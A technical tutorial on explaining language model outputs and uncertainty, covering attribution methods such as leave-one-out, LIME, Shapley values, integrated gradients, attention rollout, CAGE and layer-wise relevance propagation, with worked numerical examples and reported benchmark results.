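# Explaining language model outputs and uncertainty with attribution and concept relevance

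## What is explained, in what units, and what counts as uncertainty

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input, or each unit inside a model, contributed to an output. For a language model, they often score every word of the prompt, and a high score marks a word that pushed the model towards the text it produced. Concept-relevance methods score internal units that stand for something a person can name, such as a neuron that responds to legal vocabulary. Researchers use these scores to find out why a model produced a given sentence and whether it relied on the wrong evidence. A smaller body of work uses them to study why a model is uncertain between answers and which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

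### From tokens to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Most current models do this with a transformer, a neural network built as a stack of similar layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in terms of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Before the first layer, this vector is the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training.

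Each layer adds to the stream twice. Attention comes first and carries information from earlier positions to later ones. A layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a query vector at the current position, plus a key vector and a value vector at every position up to and including it. The dot product of the query with a key measures how well they match. A softmax turns these dot products into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head then sums the value vectors in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the stream. A word can therefore affect what follows through both the weight it receives and the content of its value vector.

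The feed-forward block comes next and processes each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons responds to some pattern in the stream with a number, its activation, and adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by that number, to the stream.

After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score per vocabulary token, the logit $z_w$, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

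$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one.

### The target

Every attribution needs a target, the single number that it explains. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". If the target is the logit of "barking", the obvious choice, attributions usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word calls for a verb in "-ing", but it does not explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking", which fit the grammar equally well.

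Yin and Neubig's answer was to explain the difference between two logits. With "barking" against "crying" as the target, "dog" stands out. With "barking" against "walking", "stop" does, because barking is the sort of thing people want stopped. Some invented figures show how the choice of target can reverse a ranking:

| Prompt | Logit of "barking" | Logit of "crying" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
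| Complete | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Without "dog" | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Without "from" | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The leave-one-out effect of a word is the change in the target when that word is removed. If the target is the logit of "barking", the effect of "from" is 4 and that of "dog" is 3. If the target is the difference between the logits of "barking" and the other verb, the effect of "from" drops to 0, because it raises both logits equally, and that of "dog" is 2.5. Either target is valid, but the first measures how much a word raises the logit of "barking", while the second measures how much it favors "barking" over the other verb.

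The difference between two tokens' logits also determines their relative probability, so a difference of 2 always makes one token $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the other. A logit of 6 can't be interpreted by itself, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

A user who reads a whole paragraph will rarely care about one token. For a response $R$ with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and an input $x$, the target can be the log-probability of the entire response:

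$$\log P(R \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(r_i \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

If GPT-2 went on to write "barking at the neighbours", this sum would credit any word that helped at any step. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used a target of this kind to trace responses to the documents in a model's context. It also narrowed the target to a single statement by summing only over that statement's tokens and holding the earlier ones fixed. But the sum combines decisions about grammar, wording and fact, the same mixture that made the single logit of "barking" hard to interpret.

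### The unit

The second choice is which units to divide the target among. Tokens are a natural choice for a six-word prompt, but for a long article they produce thousands of small scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues worked mainly with sentences, though their definition allows words, paragraphs or whole documents. A sentence score doesn't show which word in the sentence mattered, while token scores can miss joint effects. The course notes in Bau Lab's *Week 7* point out that two tokens can matter together when neither matters alone. If a prompt mentions the dog twice, deleting just one mention may change nothing, so each would get a leave-one-out effect near zero.

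A unit can also be something inside the model, such as an attention head, a neuron, or a sparse autoencoder feature, which is a direction in the model's activations, learned so that only a few such directions are active at once. Because heads and neurons only add to the residual stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write each logit as a sum of direct contributions from these units, if they treat the normalisation steps between layers as fixed. A neuron's direct contribution is its activation times the dot product of its output vector with the token's column in the unembedding matrix. This leaves out indirect effects, and a neuron in an early layer may affect the logit mostly by changing what later heads attend to. Methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the target backward through every layer, are meant to include those effects too. Unlike a word's score, an internal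 unit's score explains nothing until somebody has established what the unit responds to.

Whatever the unit, these scores concern what caused the model's output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish the parts of a text that led a model to make a statement from the parts that support the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and reports the opposite, that sentence caused the statement but does not support it. An attribution method should therefore rank the sentence first, even though a citation tool would be right to omit it.

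### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes or does. Plausibility is how well it matches what people think should matter. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept confusing the two. They gave the example of a judge who is shown a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, where an explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model may be worse than none. They concluded that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human opinion of the explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation.

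Yin and Neubig tested contrastive targets on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. They checked whether the scores picked out the word that determines the correct form, such as the plural subject that requires a plural verb. Contrastive scores did so more often than ordinary ones, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. This is good evidence that the scores look sensible to a linguist, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, but the model might have used some other cue.

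Tests of faithfulness usually change the input. A deletion curve plots the target as one removes parts of the input in order of their attribution, and a steep early fall suggests that the scores identified what the model relied on. The curve is only a proxy, partly because text with parts missing is unlike the model's usual input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to pass every test. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that may vary by task and kind of input, which seems the only workable reading of the results since.

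### Measuring uncertainty

The most direct measure of a model's uncertainty is predictive entropy, the spread of its probability distribution over the next token. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, give the standard formula, with the sum running over the vocabulary:

$$H = -\sum_{w} p(w) \log p(w)$$

With natural logarithms, four equally likely tokens give an entropy of about 1.39. If one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17. Some authors use the same name for the entropy of whole responses, which is a different quantity.

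Next-token entropy mixes doubt about the answer with freedom of wording. A model may hesitate between opening with "Paris" and opening with "It's" and still be in no doubt about the capital of France. Response uncertainty avoids part of this problem by asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how much the answers vary. Its best-known form is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute in three steps. They sample about ten answers. A second language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same cluster when each implies the other in the context of the question. Finally they add up the probabilities within each cluster $c$, rescale them to sum to one, and take the entropy over clusters:

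$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c) \log P(c)$$

A variant for models that do not reveal their probabilities uses the fraction of answers in each cluster. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls it cluster-assignment entropy. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. If six of ten answers named one variant and four the other, this entropy would be about 0.67. If all ten agreed, it would be zero, even if they were phrased differently.

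Researchers judge such a score by comparing it with a record of which answers were right. They usually summarize the comparison with the AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect score gives 100%. Across 30 combinations of tasks and open-weight models, Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 79.0% for semantic entropy and 69.1% for an entropy that ignores meaning. The gain is substantial, but semantic entropy still ranks roughly one pair in five in the wrong order.

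### What a high or low score can mean

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more training data could fix. Shorinwa and colleagues give the example of a model that got the seventh decimal of the square root of two wrong. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the question or the world, as with tomorrow's temperature. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes a case specific to language, in which a model has learned the answer but still gives varied responses because the question is ambiguous or has several correct answers.

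Entropy does not distinguish a gap in the model's knowledge from a question with several correct answers. If a model is asked to name an animal that lives in the desert and spreads its probability evenly over $N$ correct animals, each gets $1/N$ and the entropy is $\log N$, even though the model has no gap in its knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured this effect with 539 questions, each in three versions: one with a single answer, one with several valid answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. The study tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models and scored how well each one ranked good responses above bad ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on single-answer questions, 0.429 on questions with several valid answers, and 0.444 on a mix of single-answer and vague questions.

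The two declines had opposite causes. When a question had several valid answers, uncertainty rose for correct responses until they resembled errors. When a question was vague, uncertainty stayed too low because the models almost never asked for clarification and consistently settled on one reading. A smaller check on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same decline, using only measures that do not require access to probabilities.

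*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports a compatible result. Uncertainty scores tracked errors well on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones, such as "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", where both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are defensible answers. The scores also did not identify which questions were ambiguous. With Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 50% to 56% on three datasets, close to chance.

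Low entropy does not guarantee that an answer is true either, because entropy measures agreement among a model's outputs, not their accuracy. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time, and *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that low semantic entropy then makes the answer look reliable. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets arbitrary errors, not consistent ones.

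Models make some confident errors even when they have the relevant knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put them in a slightly different setting, such as a child's request for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these were still above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The models were small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters, but the larger of two Gemma models did no better than the smaller.

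### Two questions about uncertainty

One way to combine explanation with uncertainty is to ask which parts of the input make the model uncertain. An uncertainty attribution scores how much each word raises or lowers a measure of uncertainty, such as predictive entropy. In the prompt about the dog, deleting "dog" would probably spread the model's probability over more verbs, so the word lowers the entropy. We can check the scores by changing the words and seeing whether the entropy changes as predicted.

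Explanations can also be tested as predictors of uncertain or wrong answers. Each answer gets one score, which might come from how widely relevance is spread over the prompt or from which internal features are active. AUROC then measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, or uncertain answers from certain ones according to a separate measure of uncertainty.

An explanation can succeed at one task and fail at the other. An attribution might correctly trace a model's uncertainty about sotorasib to the drug's name without indicating which answer is right. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined the reverse case, a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to spot the errors, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model had used.

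## Attribution by removing text and by following gradients

The most direct way to find out how much a part of the input contributed is to remove it and run the model again. Anyone with access to the model's internals can instead compute gradients, which measure how fast the target would change if the numbers representing a token changed slightly. The two approaches can give the same word very different scores, even when both are applied correctly.

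### Removing text

For an input $x$ divided into $n$ units and a target $F$, the leave-one-out effect of unit $i$ is

$$\text{LOO}_i = F(x) - F(x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the input without that unit. Scoring every unit takes $n + 1$ runs of the model, one on the complete text and one with each unit removed. Every such method also needs a baseline, which is whatever replaces the missing part. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) deletes the unit. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) overwrites it with the token that marks the end of a text.

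LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes several units at once. It makes $m$ copies of the text, each lacking a random selection of units, and records the target for each copy. A list $z$ of ones and zeros shows which units a copy contains. LIME then fits a linear model that predicts the target from this list:

$$\min_{w_0,\,w} \; \sum_{k=1}^{m} \pi(z^{(k)}) \Big( F(x^{(k)}) - w_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i z_i^{(k)} \Big)^2$$

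The coefficient $w_i$ is the score of unit $i$, and $\pi$ sets the weight of each copy, which is usually higher for copies closer to the original. The user chooses $m$, which by default is in the thousands even for short texts.

Shapley values come from economic theory about how to share a cost among several people. Start with an empty text, add the units in some order, and credit each one with the change in the target when it arrives. A unit's Shapley value is its average credit over all $n!$ orders. Many orders share the same intermediate texts, so the average reduces to a sum over sets $S$ of other units:

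$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \big( F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S) \big)$$

An exact calculation still needs one run for every possible subset, or $2^n$ runs. For an article of 20 sentences that is 1,048,576 runs, so software such as the SHAP library estimates the values from a sample. Monteiro Paes and colleagues got good results from a version of LIME with five to ten runs per unit. *AtMan* (2023) had earlier been too pessimistic in stating that LIME and SHAP need several hundred thousand runs and are impractical for large language models.

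### Following gradients

Gradient times input needs one run forward through the model and one pass backward. It multiplies each component of a token's embedding $e_i$ by the gradient of the target with respect to that component, then adds up the products:

$$\text{GI}_i = \sum_k e_{ik} \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{ik}}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the embedding estimates how much the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the target kept changing at its current rate throughout. The implied baseline is therefore a zero embedding.

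The assumption often fails. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The same can happen when a language model already gives its next token a probability close to 1.

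Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the whole straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property known as completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) observes that the size and sign of the scores are meaningful because of completeness. For text, a token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding components.

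In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found this was enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they advise users to check that the scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input. A translation model needed 100 to 1,000 points because it was highly nonlinear.

For text, they recommend the zero embedding as the baseline. No word has that embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Walker and Ewetz use the embedding of the end-of-text token instead.

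### Two small examples

The function $f = x_1 x_2$ outputs 6 at the point $(2, 3)$. With zero as the baseline, removing either input changes the output to 0, so leave-one-out attributes 6 to each. Gradient times input also attributes 6 to each. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = 3$, which gives $3 \times 2 = 6$, and the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1 = 2$, which gives $2 \times 3 = 6$.

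Shapley values are computed by adding the inputs one at a time and averaging over the possible orders. If $x_1$ comes first, the output stays at 0, and $x_2$ then gets credit for all 6. In the other order $x_1$ gets all 6, so each input averages 3. Integrated gradients raises both inputs together along a straight line. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5 over the line. Multiplying by the value of $x_1$ gives $1.5 \times 2 = 3$. For $x_2$ the average gradient is 1, which gives $1 \times 3 = 3$.

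In the second example, two words carry the same evidence. The output is 1 if either word is present and 0 otherwise. Deleting one word doesn't change the output, so leave-one-out gives 0 to each. The Shapley calculation credits the whole output to whichever word is added first, so each word averages 0.5. The gradient methods need a function that also covers partly present words, such as $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. This function is flat when both words are present, so gradient times input gives 0 to each. Integrated gradients also includes gradients from the part of the path where the function rises, and gives 0.5 to each.

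| Method | $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3) | Either word suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 3 and 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 and 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME, all four combinations weighted equally | 3 and 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

All of these numbers are correct. A leave-one-out score of 6 means that the output would fall by 6 if that input alone were removed. The two scores add up to 12, twice the output, because the whole output depends on each input, so they can't be shares of the output. The two Shapley values of 3 are shares, since they add up to the output of 6, but they don't predict the effect of removing one input.

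The zeros in the second example are easier to misread. They mean that neither word is necessary while the other is there, so a user who thought both were irrelevant and deleted them would lose the entire output. Shapley values help avoid this mistake by giving each word 0.5, but they would also give each word 0.5 if both were needed for an output of 1. Leave-one-out distinguishes these cases, giving each word 1 when both are needed and 0 when either is enough. It is therefore the better guide to whether an answer would survive the loss of one paragraph, while Shapley values are better for finding all the paragraphs that carry the evidence. But if an article states a fact ten times, each mention may get only a tenth of the credit, and a reader who looks only at high scores could miss it.

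Shapley values and integrated gradients can assign different credit to the same inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline. On the straight line from the baseline to that point, $x_1$ is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients gives it the full credit of 1 and $x_2$ none. The Shapley values are 0.5 each. The researchers call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

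The baseline matters as much as the method. If the baseline for the product is $(1, 1)$ instead of zero, the change to explain is only $6 - 1 = 5$. Shapley values and integrated gradients then both give 2 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$, so the two variables are no longer tied, even though the function and the input are the same.

### Attention rollout

A transformer's attention weights are available after a single run, and they look like a ready-made record of which tokens the model used. But a layer's weights connect positions within that layer, and by the later layers each position already mixes information from many tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. The usual version, which *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies to an image model, averages the weights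 over the heads in each layer to get a matrix $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$. It then mixes in the identity matrix $I$, to represent what the residual stream carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2} \bar{A}^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

Suppose a text has two tokens, and in every layer the second puts 60% of its attention on the first and 40% on itself. Averaging with the identity matrix changes these shares to 30% and 70%. After two layers the first token's share is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 51\%$, and after twelve it is almost 99%. The share keeps growing because the first token can attend only to itself, so none of its share returns to the second. In a deep language model, rollout can therefore give early tokens high scores for reasons that have little to do with their meaning.

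Rollout has neither a baseline nor a target. Its scores for "dog" and "from" would be the same whether we were explaining why GPT-2 predicted "barking" or why it preferred "barking" to "crying". It also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the model's hidden states change. Layer-wise relevance propagation also works layer by layer, but it starts from a chosen target.

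*AtMan* tested rollout on generative models, although rollout was designed for classifiers. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which suppresses attention to parts of the input. This metric compares the scores with a reference for what should matter, so it is evidence about plausibility. Still, the gap is large enough to make rollout a poor first choice for generated text.

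The costs and baselines of the six methods compare as follows:

| Method | Model runs for $n$ units | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ | Deleted or replaced text |
| LIME | Set by the user, thousands by default | Deleted or replaced text |
| Shapley values, exact | $2^n$ | Deleted or replaced text |
| Gradient times input | 1, with a backward pass | Zero embedding, by implication |
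| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300, each with a backward pass | Zero embedding or another chosen vector |
| Attention rollout | 1 | None |

### From one prediction to a generated answer

Most of these methods were first developed for classifiers, which take a short input and return one number per class. A language model may instead take a long report and return a paragraph. Monteiro Paes and colleagues built MExGen to adapt LIME and SHAP to this setting, in particular to summaries and to answers based on a supplied document.

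MExGen first turns the generated text into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, it uses the average log-probability of the original response's tokens. If only text is available, MExGen generates a new response from each altered document and measures how similar it is to the original response. One such measure, BERTScore, matches the words of the two responses using embeddings from another model.

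These targets rank the document's parts differently. For DistilBART, a small summarization model, the rank correlation between scores based on log-probability and scores based on text similarity was only 0.43 to 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. Scores based on different similarity measures correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.68 to 0.95. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities where they are available, because scores based on them performed best when the evaluation used a different measure.

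To save runs, MExGen scores whole sentences first and then divides only the most important ones into phrases or words. It also limits how much text it removes at a time. Its version of LIME deletes at most two or three units per copy. Its version of SHAP, called L-SHAP, deletes a few near neighbours along with the unit $i$ that it is scoring:

$$\xi_i = \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{A \subseteq N_i,\; |A| \le K} \binom{|N_i|}{|A|}^{-1} \big( F(x_{-A}) - F(x_{-(A \cup \{i\})}) \big)$$

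Here $N_i$ contains the units within one or two places of unit $i$, and $K$ is the largest number of neighbours to delete together. If $N_i$ contained every other unit and $K$ were $n - 1$, this would be the full Shapley value. With one neighbour on each side, the model runs on at most eight versions of the text per unit, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the document's length.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the scores on eight model-dataset pairs. They plotted how far the target fell as they deleted up to 20% of the tokens, then measured the area under this deletion curve, where a larger area is better. MExGen's methods beat PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's method for text, on seven of the eight pairs, although PartitionSHAP got at least as many runs. When Llama-3-8B answered SQuAD questions, the areas were 57.0 for L-SHAP, 56.4 for the LIME version and 38.5 for PartitionSHAP.

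Plain leave-one-out scored 54.9 there, and in all eight pairings it came within 2.5 points of MExGen's best method. That is a strong argument for using it when compute is limited. But the result doesn't show that redundancy is harmless. With the larger models, all three methods used leave-one-out to choose the sentences. They also delete only a few units at a time, and L-SHAP deletes only adjacent ones, so none of them is likely to detect that the first and last paragraphs of an article state the same fact.

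Asking the model which passages it used takes even less compute. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had two models rank the numbered parts of a news article by their importance for the summary. On one dataset, Granite-3.3-8B's ranking reached an area of 9.5, compared with 18.9 for leave-one-out with log-probabilities. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, came closer on the other dataset, with 13.5 compared with MExGen's best of 14.1. Today's best models are well ahead of both and may do better.

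In the study, 88 machine-learning practitioners also judged which explanations best showed how the model had produced a summary. Scores based on BERTScore were favored by 57%, and those based on log-probability by 35%. The practitioners rated the LIME version above L-SHAP, though the two had performed almost equally in the deletion tests. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations seem, so they don't outweigh the deletion results.

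### Averaging over replacements

Deleting "dog" from "Can you stop the dog from" leaves a broken sentence, and part of any change in the output may come from the damage. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the position and average over every token that could have stood there. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, the score of the token at position $i$ is

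$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{w} P(r \mid p \text{ with } w \text{ at } i)\; P(w \mid \text{rest of } p)}$$

The denominator is the probability of the response when the token is unknown. A language model predicts from left to right, so it doesn't directly give the last factor, the probability of a token given the words on both sides. We can compute this factor with Bayes' rule by multiplying the probability of each candidate $w$ given the text before it by the probability of the text after it once $w$ is in place, then rescaling the products to sum to one.

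Suppose, with invented figures, that the rest of the prompt makes "dog" 60% likely, "baby" 30% and "car" 10%, and that the chance of "barking" is 50% after "dog", 1% after "baby" and zero after "car". With the token unknown, "barking" has a probability of $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.303$. The score of "dog" is $\log(0.5 / 0.303)$, or about 0.50. If the rest of the prompt had made "dog" 99% likely and "baby" 1%, the score would drop to about 0.01. The model might rely on "dog" just as heavily in both cases, but the word adds less when the rest of the prompt already implies it. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the word.

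For this reason, Shilpika and colleagues read each score alongside the entropy of the token's possible replacements. When a score is near zero, low entropy means the token is predictable from its context, while high entropy means it is hard to predict but makes no difference to the response. This entropy concerns the prompt, so it is separate from the model's uncertainty about its answer.

They computed the scores for eight models and seven prompts. Most tokens with scores near zero also had low entropy. The exceptions came mainly from two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. They take this as a sign that those models had learned the distribution of their training text less well, which is plausible, but seven prompts are little evidence for it.

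A negative score means that the average replacement would have made the response more likely. Shilpika and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B a text about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", and asked when the probe was launched. The model gave the right year, followed by a jumble of question marks and remarks about grammar. The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the more likely replacements pointed towards "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model began by clearly stating that the answer was 1997. The attribution led to an edit that worked, which makes it more useful than a highlight that only looks sensible.

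In tests on six of the models, the method usually did better than gradient times input, LIME and three other methods, or came close. The models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The method also requires a lot of computation, because the sum runs over the entire vocabulary at every position. A prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 require a million evaluations. Shilpika and colleagues suggest restricting the sum to likely replacements, but haven't tested how much that would reduce accuracy.

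### Influence through intermediate steps

When a model reasons in writing, its earlier sentences become input for its later ones. Suppose a problem gives the price of a ticket, and the model works out the cost of four tickets and uses that cost in its final answer. If we delete the price from the prompt but keep the model's working, the final answer may stay just as likely, because the working still contains the cost. Leave-one-out can therefore give the price a score near zero, as it can when two words carry the same evidence.

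CAGE, the method of Walker and Ewetz, follows influence through these steps. It scores every generated sentence against everything before it, including the model's own earlier sentences, using any existing attribution method. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each sentence's incoming scores sum to one. These scores form a matrix $A$, and the total influence along all paths is

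$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Suppose a model reads a two-sentence prompt, writes an intermediate step and then gives an answer. The step draws 0.9 of its score from the first sentence and 0.1 from the second. The answer draws 0.1 from the first sentence, 0.2 from the second and 0.7 from the step. If we count only direct influence on the answer, the second sentence matters twice as much as the first. CAGE also divides the step's 0.7 between the two sentences in proportion to their influence on the step. The first sentence then gets $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.73$ and the second gets $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.27$, so the first now ranks higher.

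Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up direct influences and ignoring the steps between. They used five underlying methods: two forms of leave-one-out, one that replaces text with plausible alternatives, integrated gradients, and integrated gradients multiplied by attention. The models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. There were three tasks:

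- **MorehopQA** has questions that require several facts from a long passage and then some reasoning.
- **Facts** lists nine claims and asks the model to repeat three of them.
- **Math** consists of word problems padded with irrelevant sentences.

In the deletion test, Walker and Ewetz replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens and plotted the probability of the original output, so a smaller area under the curve is better. They computed the area in two ways, one of which also accounts for the size of the scores, and used 500 examples from each dataset.

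CAGE won all 40 comparisons on MorehopQA and Facts with 8-billion-parameter models, covering five methods, two models and two measures on each dataset. The average improvement was 11% and the largest was 30%. CAGE also won all 40 comparisons on Math, covering five methods, four models and two measures, with an average improvement of 16%. With the smaller models on MorehopQA and Facts, it won another 40 out of 40.

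The wins are consistent enough that the direction of the effect is hard to doubt, but the 120 comparisons share models, examples and closely related measures, so they amount to far fewer than 120 independent tests. The wins also varied in size. With leave-one-out, Qwen 3 8B's area on MorehopQA fell from 0.305 to 0.230. With the other form of leave-one-out, which measures the change in the whole probability distribution, its area on Facts fell only from 0.185 to 0.184.

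On Math, Walker and Ewetz also counted how many of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the score. CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%, which the abstract highlights. Even its best result, 0.635, left more than a third of the relevant sentences outside the expected range. The measure assumes that the model should use every relevant sentence about equally, so it reflects plausibility more than faithfulness.

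Setting negative scores to zero keeps the calculation stable, but it also erases evidence against an answer, such as a sentence that made the model less likely to give it. Walker and Ewetz defend both this step and the rescaling with a test on 100 examples, and report that relaxing either one consistently made the results worse. Their figures for Qwen 3 8B include a small exception. Dropping the rescaling raised the area from 0.186 to 0.212 with leave-one-out, which is worse, but lowered it slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346, with integrated gradients times attention.

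The rescaling also makes the prompt's scores for each generated sentence add up to one, even if the model took the answer from memory and barely used the prompt. CAGE can still show which sentence of a document mattered most, but the total can't be used to spot unsupported answers because it is the same whether or not the model relied on the document.

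## Layer-wise relevance propagation through a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the target among the parts of a model one layer at a time, starting at the output. If the target is the logit of "barking", LRP first divides that number among the inputs to the last layer. It then divides each of those shares among the inputs to the layer below, and continues until it reaches the token embeddings. A token's score is the total relevance of its embedding's components. LRP also gives every neuron a score, and the whole calculation takes about as much compute as a gradient.

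The original LRP rules, published in 2015 for image classifiers, did not cover the ways transformers multiply and normalise their activations. Two sets of additional rules are now in common use. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proposed the set now called CP-LRP, which sends relevance through the values in each attention head but not through the attention weights. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proposed rules that send relevance through both.

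### Conservation and linear layers

LRP aims to keep the total relevance the same in every layer:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(0)} = \sum_i R_i^{(1)} = \cdots = \sum_i R_i^{(L)} = F(x)$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $F(x)$ is the target. This property is called conservation. Integrated gradients has a similar property, completeness, but only for the input as a whole. If every layer conserves relevance, a neuron with a relevance of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of a target of 2, whichever layer it is in.

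The basic rule covers linear layers, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called the bias:

$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i + b_j$$

The output is already a sum, so input $i$ contributes $w_{ji} x_i$ to it, which is a fraction $w_{ji} x_i / z_j$ of the total. The input should therefore get that fraction of the output's relevance $R_j$. An input usually feeds many outputs, so we add up what it gets from each. The result is the epsilon rule:

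$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji} x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1, the weights are 3 and −2, and the bias is 1. The output is $6 - 2 + 1 = 5$. If the output's relevance is also 5, and we ignore $\varepsilon$, the inputs' relevance scores are 6 and −2. The second score is negative because that input lowered the output.

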